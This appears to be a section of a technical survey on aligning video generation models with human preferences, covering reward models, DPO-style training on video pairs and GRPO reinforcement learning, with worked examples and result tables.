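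RewardVerse trains a model to write rubrics and to apply them. The model writes each rubric from the prompt and the quality in question before it sees the video, so it can't adapt the criteria to a particular clip. The reward for a rubric is $\sigma(s^w-s^l)$, the Bradley–Terry probability of the human choice, where $s^w$ and $s^l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected videos. A second loss matches the gap between the two scores to the gap between people's ratings, since otherwise the model could raise its reward by exaggerating score differences.

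Training RewardVerse took only 480 preference pairs, 30 for each of 16 qualities. Across those qualities, its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the same pairs without rubrics. Its advantage over existing reward models depends on the measure. On the ten qualities that all of them cover, its ordinary correlation was 0.55 and the next best was 0.47, but its lead in rank correlation was smaller, at 0.45 against VideoScore2's 0.43. On VideoGen-RewardBench, it reached 66.0% for visual quality, while VideoReward, which was trained on 182,000 comparisons, reached 75.6%.

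In a short test of reinforcement learning for visual quality, Tang and colleagues trained Wan 2.2 with each model as the reward. VBench's imaging quality score rose by about the same amount with both, from 0.640 to 0.653 with RewardVerse and to 0.648 with VideoReward. The main difference was in prompt matching, which was not part of the reward. That score rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse but fell to 0.392 with VideoReward.

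### The generator as its own scorer

A generator trained on preferences already contains a reward model, in a sense. At the optimum of the explicit objective, a video's reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so comparing the tuned model with its reference model should recover the reward. The probability of a finished video is out of reach, but a low flow-matching error roughly indicates a high probability. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, use that error as a substitute:

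$$\hat r(x_1,c)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0}\Big[\big\|u_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2-\big\|u_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

To score a clip, the system adds noise to its latent and has both the tuned model and the reference model predict the velocity. The clip scores well if the tuned model's prediction is more accurate than the reference model's. This method needs no decoder or separate scoring network, but each noise level requires a pass through two full-size generators.

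Fu and colleagues tuned Wan 2.1 models on 79,797 pairs of videos that annotators had judged for motion quality, then tested them on 4,800 other pairs. The 14-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 89.0% of pairs, while the latent reward model of Mi and colleagues reached 82.6% and a VideoReward-style model with 8 billion parameters reached 78.3%. Even at the highest noise levels, where little of the clip remains visible, GenRM-Flow reached 84.6%.

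The 89.0% probably overstates how well the method would do on new videos. Fu and colleagues set the test pairs aside at random, and each of the 48,757 clips appears in about three training pairs on average, so most test pairs must consist of clips that the model was also trained on in other comparisons. The ten generators also differ widely in age and quality, so knowing which one made each clip may be enough to predict many of the labels. All three methods had the same advantage, but a large generator may be better at exploiting it.

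The results from training generators do not depend on that split. Reinforcement learning with GenRM-Flow's scores raised the 14-billion-parameter model's dynamic degree on VBench from 65.5 to 74.9, compared with 71.8 when the scores came from the latent reward model and 70.4 when they came from the VideoReward-style one. Motion smoothness and subject consistency also rose slightly, so the added movement did not make the videos less stable on these measures.

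## From late 2024: training on pairs of better and worse videos

GenRM-Flow treats a generator that has already learned from preferences as a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses the same relation between generator and reward to train the generator on preferences. It trains on pairs of better and worse clips, with no reward model in the training loop. Each update needs only noised copies of stored clips, so the model does not generate new videos during training.

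### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Putting the closed-form reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, into the Bradley–Terry probability cancels $Z$ and leaves

$$P(x^w\succ x^l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right).$$

DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts its weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible:

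$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right).$$

A diffusion model can't supply these probabilities. For images, Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) instead uses the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps. If the sampler adds a little randomness at each step, this probability is a product of Gaussians, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. In each term, only the squared prediction error depends on the model, so the log-ratio of the two models becomes a difference between their errors. The steps that led to a stored clip are unknown, so training adds noise to the clip instead, as in pretraining, and picks one noise level at random for each update.

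Liu and colleagues carried this over to flow matching as Flow-DPO. Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the squared error of the model's predicted velocity on a noised copy of clip $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's error on the same copy. With the weight $w=\beta/2$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-w\big[\,(e_\theta(x^w)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^w))-(e_\theta(x^l)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^l))\,\big]\Big).$$

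Suppose $w=50$ and the reference model's error is 0.110 on the winner and 0.120 on the loser. At the start of training, the trained and reference models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training then lowers the winner's error to 0.100 and raises the loser's to 0.130, the bracket becomes −0.020, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.313. The pair's influence on an update is proportional to $w(1-\sigma)$, which has fallen from 25 to about 13.

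### Flow-DPO and its alternatives

VideoDPO, one of the first uses of DPO on video, appeared in December 2024 and built its pairs automatically, using only existing quality measures. It combined these measures into one score for each generated clip, formed pairs from the scores, and gave more weight to pairs with a clearer difference. *DenseDPO* notes that VideoDPO's own results show a loss of motion.

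Liu and colleagues had people's choices for 182,000 pairs, but they relabelled the pairs with VideoReward before training the generator, so that they could use the same reward model to evaluate the results. The generator was an internal model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained using LoRA adapters.

Besides Flow-DPO, "Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback" tested SFT on the preferred clips and also tested reward-weighted regression (Flow-RWR), which multiplies each clip's ordinary loss by $e^{r}$. This weighting follows from the same closed form for $\pi^*$. If the training clips came from the reference model, weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$ would make $\pi^*$ the training target. The clips actually came from 12 other generators, so the target was a reweighted version of those generators' output. Like the weighting in GigaVideo-1, Flow-RWR has no negative weights, so it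 never pushes the model away from a clip.

The table gives the percentage of clips that VideoReward scored above the pretrained model's, on prompts from the public set VideoGen-Eval. The last column uses VBench's own prompts.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench Total Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.19 |
| SFT on preferred clips | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.31 |
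| Flow-RWR | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, weight from the derivation | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant weight | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.41 |

The two Flow-DPO rows differ only in how they weight noise levels. Diffusion-DPO measures errors in the predicted noise. A velocity prediction $u$ implies the noise estimate $x_t-tu$, so the noise error is $t^2$ times the velocity error, and adapting Diffusion-DPO exactly to velocity prediction multiplies $w$ by $t^2$. That weight is zero for pure noise and largest for nearly clean clips. At noisy steps, the small weight makes the first updates weak, but it also lets the gap between winner and loser grow much further before $\sigma$ flattens out. The model can then keep drifting from the reference model at those steps after it has settled at the others. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and got better text alignment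 with a constant weight at every $\beta$ they tried.

Since VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, the large win rates mostly show how well each method raises that one score. On VBench, which was not used in training, constant-weight Flow-DPO leads the pretrained model by only 0.22 points. People who compared clips from the two models also preferred Flow-DPO overall.

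The third method, Flow-NRG, is the steering during sampling that showed how the three quality scores conflict. It leaves the weights alone and adds the gradient of a reward to the velocity at each step. In the notation used here,

$$\tilde u=u_\theta(x_t,t,c)+\lambda\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla_{x_t} r(x_t,t,c),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The team trained the reward model on preference pairs with the same noise added to both clips. When they steered for motion alone on a set of difficult prompts, the steered clips won 74.6% of comparisons. With a reward model trained on clean latents they won only 38.6%, which is worse than not steering at all.

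Flow-DPO had a limit of its own. With too much training, the videos deteriorated badly even as their alignment on particular qualities improved.

### When both clips become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two clips. In the example, suppose the winner's error had risen to 0.112 instead of falling, while the loser's rose to 0.150. The bracket would be −0.028 and the loss 0.220, which is lower than the 0.313 of the first outcome. Yet the model would predict the preferred clip worse than before training. Low error stands for high probability, so the preferred clip would have become less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to clips outside the pair, and the loss does not constrain what those clips look like.

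| Outcome | Winner's error | Loser's error | DPO loss | Loss with the loser's term halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Winner improves | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.313 | 0.387 |
| Both get worse | 0.112 | 0.150 | 0.220 | 0.420 |

*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. The winners were real videos, and the losers were the model's own versions, generated from the same prompt and, for image-to-video training, the same first frame. The loss dropped quickly, but the errors on both winners and losers rose sharply, and the generated videos developed a grid-like blur. A pretrained model has little room to reduce its error on good clips, so it can widen the gap more easily by increasing its error on bad ones.

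To fix this, they add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner, $\rho\,e_\theta(x^w)$. In the example, any $\rho$ above about 7.7 gives the first outcome a lower loss than the second. Du and colleagues set $\rho$ to $w(1-\sigma)$, which is 25 at the start of the example. The pull towards the winner then always has twice the weight of the push away from the loser.

On 495 test cases with human activities, raters preferred the video quality of Reg-DPO to that of plain DPO by 262 to 129, and to that of SFT on the same real videos by 258 to 142. Dynamic degree also separates the methods:

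| Test set | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | Reg-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities | 52.1 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
| Mixed subjects | 68.2 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

SFT reduced motion on both sets, even though the team had filtered static scenes out of the training videos. DPO on the same videos did not, so in this case the comparison with worse clips prevented the loss of motion caused by imitation alone.

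Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, trace likelihood displacement to two kinds of pairs. If the model barely distinguishes the two clips, an update affects both almost equally, so lowering the loser's likelihood also lowers the winner's. If the model already separates them widely, $1-\sigma$ is close to zero and the winner's likelihood stops rising. The term "displacement" fits this second case only loosely, because the winner's likelihood doesn't fall.

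Their method, PG-DPO, has a remedy for each. For close pairs, it multiplies the loser's term by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. The last column of the example table shows that halving this term is enough to put the two outcomes back in the right order. For well-separated pairs, a second factor shifts the loss towards simply raising the winner's probability relative to the reference model. The formulas match this description only loosely. With $\hat r=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the first factor is

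$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(K\,\frac{\hat r^w-\hat r^l}{\hat r^l+\epsilon}\right),$$

which equals one half when the margin is zero. It also moves the wrong way as the margin grows if $\hat r^l$ is negative, and a negative $\hat r^l$ is what training aims for.

Xu and colleagues generated four clips for each prompt and took the ones that VideoReward scored highest and lowest, for 3,000 pairs in all. The same reward model then gave these scores for motion quality and visual quality:

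| Training | Wan2.1-14B, motion | Wan2.1-14B, visual | VideoCrafter2, motion | VideoCrafter2, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| SFT on winners | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| VideoDPO | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| PG-DPO | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning Wan on the winning videos worked slightly better than VideoDPO, so training on pairs with a preference loss isn't always better than imitating the winners. The same fine-tuning made the older VideoCrafter2 much worse. PG-DPO did best on both models, and also scored best on image scorers that weren't used to choose the pairs.

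### Why annotators choose slow clips

A model can learn the wrong preference from human labels even when every label is correct. In the earlier example, 80% of the pretrained model's clips are nearly still, and half of its lively clips contain a distorted limb. Suppose annotators compare two random clips, choose the one with fewer visible errors, and call it a tie if neither has fewer. Then 16% of pairs contain a still clip and a distorted lively one, and 2% contain two lively clips, only one of which is distorted. A still clip therefore beats a moving one in eight out of nine pairs that aren't ties, even though no annotator asked for less motion.

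*DenseDPO* reports this bias in practice. The researchers, most of them at Snap, generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and had people choose the better one based on prompt match, visual quality and consistency over time. About 10,000 pairs had a clear winner. Training with DPO on these pairs improved almost every measure but reduced the amount of motion.

The fix changes how the pairs arise. The team took a real video $x$ and mixed it with two different samples of noise,

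$$(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^a,\qquad (1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^b,$$

with $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, then let the model denoise both. At that noise level the layout and the course of the movement survive, and the model has to reinvent the details. The two clips show the same dancer making the same steps, perhaps with a broken hand in one of them, so a preference between them can't be a preference for stillness. Both clips have to use the same $\eta$. When the levels differed, the model quickly reached a low loss without producing better videos, and the team suspects that it learned to recognise the noise level.

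StructuralDPO, a variant that trains on whole-clip labels for such pairs, preserved more motion than ordinary DPO, but its videos had lower visual quality and matched their prompts less well. The pairs are less varied, and they also expose a flaw in the loss. Large parts of the two clips are nearly identical and look like real footage. In those parts, DPO lowers the model's error on the winner and raises it on the loser, and the two effects should roughly cancel. But an artifact makes the model's predictions slightly worse throughout the rest of the clip. Larger errors produce larger gradients, so the push away from the loser outweighs the push toward the winner, and the model unlearns good footage. To check this, the researchers blurred the centre of 5,195 real images and measured the errors of Flux, an open image generator. Its error in the untouched surroundings rose as the blur became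 stronger.

DenseDPO therefore narrows the labels. Because the clips run in parallel, annotators can compare them second by second, giving each segment $f$ a label $l_f$ of +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. With $d_f(x)$ for the difference $e_\theta-e_{\text{ref}}$ within that segment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-w\sum_{f} l_f\,\big[d_f(x^a)-d_f(x^b)\big]\Big).$$

In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip was better than the other in some segments. A single label for the whole clip would have trained the model to imitate the better clip even in the segments where it was worse. Labelling 10,000 pairs by segment took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs a single label each, and over 80% of the segment-labelled pairs had at least one usable segment.

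The next table shows dynamic degree on two sets of prompts with demanding motion. VisionReward supplied the other two scores, on the first set.

| Training | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Visual quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 83.7 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| SFT on 55,000 real videos | 83.3 | 84.9 | 0.205 | 0.773 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.3 | 72.6 | 0.371 | 0.867 |
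| StructuralDPO | 84.7 | 80.0 | 0.341 | 0.843 |
| DenseDPO | 85.4 | 84.7 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

DenseDPO keeps the gains of ordinary DPO and returns motion to about its level before training. It adds little motion beyond that, as one would expect from pairs that hold motion constant. Participants in a user study saw clearly more motion in its videos than in those from ordinary DPO, and gave the two similar ratings otherwise. SFT barely changed the model here, whereas Du and colleagues found that it reduced motion.

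The improvement over StructuralDPO seems to come from the segment labels, since it disappeared when the team merged each pair's labels into one majority vote and trained on that. Flipping 40% of the labels hurt visual quality and text alignment more than discarding half of them, so label accuracy mattered more than quantity.

### Machine labels for short segments

Short segments also made automatic labels usable. Labels from OpenAI's GPT o3, a general model that can reason about images, matched people's judgments on only 53.5% of five-second pairs, close to guessing. Agreement rose to 70.0% on one-second segments, and a majority vote over the segments gave 70.6% for whole clips. The specialised VisionReward reached 72.5% on segments but 62.1% on whole clips. Part of GPT o3's accuracy came from running each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two clips, and counting inconsistent answers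 as a tie.

| Source of labels | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| GPT o3, segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

Training on machine labels worked almost as well as training on human labels, but it used pairs from all 55,000 videos, compared with 10,000 for the human labels. GPT o3 recognised obvious faults such as distorted faces. It did not recognise movements like a cartwheel, which take longer than the one second of video it was shown.

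Some scorers reproduce the annotators' bias against moving objects. *DenseDPO* froze 10,000 generated clips by repeating a single frame. VisionReward scored the frozen version higher about 70% of the time, while VideoReward did so only 18% to 20% of the time. VisionReward learned how to weight its separate scores from people's overall choices, which carry this bias, whereas VideoReward averages its three scores. A developer who generates labels with an overall preference score may therefore reintroduce the bias that careful pairing removed.

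### Real videos as winners

Human labelling is slow, whatever the length of the segments. Du and colleagues needed about ten days to label 9,788 pairs, and only 10.9% had both a clear difference and a good winner. They also paired real videos with generated ones, which required no labelling. Raters preferred the model trained on these pairs to one trained on labelled pairs by 217 to 95. This method relies on the assumption that real footage is always better, which later projects also use to teach models physics.

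*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DF-DPO, which uses a real video as the winner and an edited copy as the loser, so no clips need to be generated. The edits reverse the clip, shuffle short blocks of frames, or add blur, noise and colour shifts. The ranking therefore depends on the developer's choice of edits, and it isn't always right, since a rolling wave or a spinning wheel may look fine in reverse.

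They trained the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX, an open generator, with an SFT term in the loss to hold it near real footage. Thirty people rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| SFT | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| DF-DPO | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

The gain in motion is large, but these ratings are the only quantitative evidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate generation errors imperfectly. As with the IsoVRM reward models, learning to avoid shuffled frames may do little to reduce the errors a generator actually makes.

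Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Generative Details*, use the pretrained model to make the worse video in each pair from a real clip. Their method, LocalDPO, draws a random closed shape that moves and turns through the clip. It then adds heavy noise and has the model denoise the clip, restoring everything outside the shape from the original after each step. The result is the real video with one region regenerated by the model, including whatever it typically gets wrong. Each pair requires a single generation and no judge to compare the videos.

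The loss then looks mainly inside the shape. With $M$ equal to 1 inside and 0 outside, $|M|$ for the number of latent positions inside and $N$ for the total, the error becomes

$$e^M_\theta(x)=\frac{N}{|M|}\,\big\|M\odot\big(u_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big)\big\|^2,$$

so a small region counts as much as a large one. This is close to what the *DenseDPO* analysis calls for, because identical parts of the two clips act as ties. LocalDPO still adds an ordinary DPO loss over the whole clip, and a small SFT term. In an ablation, those two terms alone did almost nothing for image quality, and the regional loss produced nearly all of the gain.

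| Model | Measure | None | SFT | Ordinary DPO | LocalDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Imaging quality | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.708 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Motion quality | 0.774 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 0.717 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Imaging quality | 0.663 | 0.686 | 0.653 | 0.711 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Motion quality | 1.601 | 1.414 | 1.550 | 1.668 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | Imaging quality | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.631 | 0.641 |
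| Wan2.1-1.3B | Motion quality | 0.547 | 0.515 | 0.526 | 0.547 |

LocalDPO clearly improved image quality on the CogVideoX models and less so on Wan, but it lowered the smallest CogVideoX's motion score, as measured by VideoReward. SFT lowered that score for all three models. Twenty people who compared CogVideoX clips preferred LocalDPO to SFT and ordinary DPO, with an average win rate of 88.9%. The study includes a baseline named after DenseDPO, but that baseline pairs videos from separate random seeds and labels them with an automatic scorer, so it doesn't test the pairing that removes the slow-motion bias.

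Huang and colleagues also paired complete real videos with complete generated ones, as Du and colleagues had done successfully, but found no benefit over ordinary DPO. They attribute this to the wide gap between the two kinds of footage. A model can separate such pairs by any difference between real and generated video, including differences viewers don't care about, much as differing noise levels revealed the preferred video in the DenseDPO experiments. The two studies don't establish when this happens. Du and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Wan model, while Huang and colleagues ran this test on the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX. A shared first frame can't fully explain Du and colleagues' success, because Reg-DPO also improved text-to-video generation, where the real and generated clips share only the prompt.

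## From 2025: reinforcement learning on the model's own videos

DPO uses preference pairs chosen before training starts. As the generator changes, it stops making some of the errors in those pairs and may start making others that the pairs don't include. Reinforcement learning generates new clips from the current model in every round, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It needs only the value of each score, so the scorer can be a neural network or a simple program that checks the lettering in a clip.

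DDPO applied this idea to image diffusion models in 2023, but it became unstable with more than about a hundred prompts. Two papers from May 2025 adapted the idea to flow matching and used thousands of prompts. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) covers images, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) covers both images and video.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Both papers treat denoising as a series of decisions, one per step. At each step, the model takes the prompt $c$, the time $t$ and the current latent $z_k$, and samples the next latent $z_{k+1}$. Its policy is the probability $\pi_\theta(z_{k+1}\mid z_k,c)$ of each possible next latent. The only reward is the score of the finished clip. The probability of a single step can be simple to compute, unlike that of the whole clip, and training can raise or lower it.

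In the ordinary flow-matching sampler, the starting noise determines every later latent. Different starting noises give different clips, but the model doesn't control the noise, and each later step has only one possible outcome, so there are no alternatives to compare. The training objective also needs the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, which isn't usable when a policy puts all its probability on one latent.

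### Adding randomness without changing the distribution

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO solve this by adding fresh noise at each step. Noise alone would blur the clip, so the sampler also needs a correction. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of latents at time $t$. Random noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$ per unit of time spreads this distribution out, changing it at the rate $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$. Suppose the sampler also moves each latent towards more probable ones with the velocity $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$. That motion changes the distribution at the rate

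$$-\nabla\!\cdot\!\Big(p_t\,\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t\Big)=-\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2p_t ,$$

and the two changes cancel. Individual latents now take random paths, but at every noise level their distribution is the same as before.

A flow-matching model already supplies the gradient in this formula. For a given video $x_1$, the noisy latent $x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$ follows a Gaussian with standard deviation $1-t$, and the gradient of its log-probability is $-x_0/(1-t)$. The model's estimate of the noise $x_0$ is $x_t-t\,u_\theta$. One step of the new sampler is therefore

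$$z_{k+1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \mu_\theta=z_k+\Big[u_\theta-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\big(z_k-t\,u_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The step removes more of the estimated noise than the deterministic sampler would and replaces it with new noise. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, so the randomness is greatest early on and fades as the clip nears completion.

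Each move now has a Gaussian distribution around $\mu_\theta$, and its log-probability is, up to a constant, $-\|z_{k+1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2\Delta t)$. To make a move more likely, training shifts $\mu_\theta$ towards the latent that the sampler reached. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) interprets this as distance-based contrastive learning and uses that view to build a version of GRPO that keeps the deterministic sampler.

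The two samplers match exactly only if the steps are infinitely small and the velocity is perfect. Real training runs use a few large steps, so the random sampler can leave some noise in the clip that the reward model scores. Xue and colleagues train with the random sampler and evaluate with a deterministic one, so their results also depend on the learned behaviour carrying over.

In Flow-GRPO's image experiments, the reward rose slowly with little randomness ($a=0.1$) and much faster with more ($a=0.7$). Far larger values of $a$ degraded the images so much that they all scored zero and training failed.

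### Learning from a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models, generates $G$ clips for one prompt and measures each against the others. If their rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of clip $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

If four clips have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255, so their advantages are −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. Training makes the moves that produced the last clip more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. The third clip has no effect.

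The size of each change depends on the ratio between the policy in training and the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated the clips:

$$\rho_{i,k}=\frac{\pi_\theta(z_{i,k+1}\mid z_{i,k},c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_{i,k+1}\mid z_{i,k},c)} .$$

With $K$ denoising steps, GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

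Clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability too much based on one group of videos. With $\delta=0.2$, the best video stops contributing to the gradient at any step that has become at least 1.2 times as likely as before, and the worst video stops contributing at any step that has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability or less. After a few updates, the system discards the videos and generates new ones.

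GRPO removes the value network, although people sometimes describe it as reinforcement learning without a reward model. Older methods such as PPO train a value network to predict the average reward the current policy will earn, then compare each result with that prediction. GRPO compares each result with the group's mean reward instead. In most video systems, a learned reward model still scores the clips, so its errors carry over into GRPO training. DanceGRPO uses VideoReward, under the name VideoAlign. Xue and colleagues' later post-training framework combines four reward models, for video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion and prompt match.

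Some image rewards do not use a learned preference model. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to put the right number of objects in the right colours and positions, with a reward calculated from an object detector's output. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of these skills, rose from 63% to 95%. Training on scenes with two to four objects also raised accuracy on scenes with five or six, from 13% to 48%. The team generated training images in 10 denoising steps and used the usual 40 only for testing, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

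### DanceGRPO on video

Xue and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, applied GRPO to HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model from Tencent, and to SkyReels-I2V, which animates images. They trained HunyuanVideo on 64 H800 GPUs with clips of 480×480 pixels, using VideoReward's scores for visual and motion quality. They dropped its text-alignment score because it was too unstable.

HunyuanVideo's visual-quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper reports these gains as 56% and 181%, with the second as its headline result. But the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so percentage gains mean little. The gains in points are almost the same, at 2.52 and 2.48. VideoReward produced these scores and was also the training signal, so the better evidence comes from human artists, who preferred the trained model's clips on 200 prompts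 for each of the two video models.

An experiment on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares several methods on a single image reward. The average score was 0.239 before training. It rose to 0.241 with DPO, 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL (which backpropagates the reward), and 0.365 with DanceGRPO. By this measure, GRPO has only a small advantage over backpropagating the reward. GRPO is more useful for video, where backpropagation takes a lot of memory, and for rewards that have no gradient.

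To keep training stable, the team started all clips for a prompt from the same noise. Clips that start from different noises differ in composition from the outset, so part of the difference in their scores reflects the starting noise and not the model's denoising steps. When the team tried different starting noises on video, training became unstable and the model exploited the reward. They also normalised each reward within the group of clips before adding the results, since one reward model's scores may spread much more widely than another's.

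For each clip, the team computed updates at a random 60% of the denoising steps. In a test with HunyuanVideo generating only single frames, the noisiest 30% of steps contributed most of what the model learned, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all steps.

The two May papers report different effects of removing the KL penalty. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out because it made little difference to their results. When Liu and colleagues removed it in a run with a learned preference reward, different random seeds began to produce nearly identical images.

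### A gradient found by random search

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a 13.6-billion-parameter model whose post-training uses GRPO. It also explains what GRPO computes for a flow-matching model. Suppose the sampler adds noise at only one step, and let $g$ be the gradient of the final reward with respect to the latent just after it. A small amount of noise $s\,\epsilon_i$, with $s=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, changes the reward of clip $i$ by about $s\,\epsilon_i\cdot g$. The components of $\epsilon_i$ are independent with variance 1, so

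$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,\epsilon_i\big]\approx s\,g .$$

Weighting each clip's noise by how far the clip's reward exceeds the group average gives, on average, the direction of the reward gradient. GRPO's first update does this, because the gradient of its objective is proportional to $A_i\,\epsilon_i\cdot\nabla_\theta u_\theta$. It estimates the direction from sampled clips instead of backpropagating through the remaining denoising steps, the decoder and the reward model.

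The estimate is very noisy. If the reward is roughly linear in the latent, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{G/d}$ for $G$ clips and $d$ latent values. A Wan clip at 720p has about 4.8 million latent values, so with a group of 16 the cosine is about 0.002 and the angle is close to 90 degrees. GRPO still works because the random parts differ from prompt to prompt and largely cancel in the shared weights, while the useful parts add up. This averaging takes many clips, which is consistent with the slow convergence the LongCat team reports for GRPO on video.

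If every sampling step is random, you can't tell from the final score which step's noise helped. LongCat therefore adds noise at only one step, chosen at random from the early part of the sampling path, and keeps the other steps deterministic. All clips for a prompt share this step and the same starting noise, so they differ only because of the noise added at that step.

The size of the update also depends on which step it is. With $a=1$, the gradient contains the factor

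$$\frac32\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\;t}{1-t}} .$$

A step at $t=0.9$ moves the weights nine times as strongly as a step of the same length at $t=0.1$. LongCat divides the loss by the square root in this formula so that every step counts equally. It also caps the added noise $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which would otherwise become too large near pure noise, at 0.45.

Another change reduces the advantages of groups with almost equal scores. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation gives rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.57 the same advantages as the four in the earlier example, though the differences are a tenth as large and may be only reward model errors. LongCat instead divides by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. If that is the earlier group's 0.255, the advantages of the close group shrink to −0.12, −0.04, 0 and 0.16.

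LongCat's rewards for visual quality, motion and prompt match all come from learned models. The motion scorer takes greyscale videos as input because it gave higher scores to certain colours when the videos were in colour.

### Noise at fewer steps

MixGRPO, from July 2025, had already combined random and deterministic steps to reduce the computation needed for training. It applies gradient updates only at the random steps, and the deterministic steps produce cleaner clips for the reward model to score. However, when Xue and colleagues applied MixGRPO to video, the reward tended to collapse if only a few steps were random.

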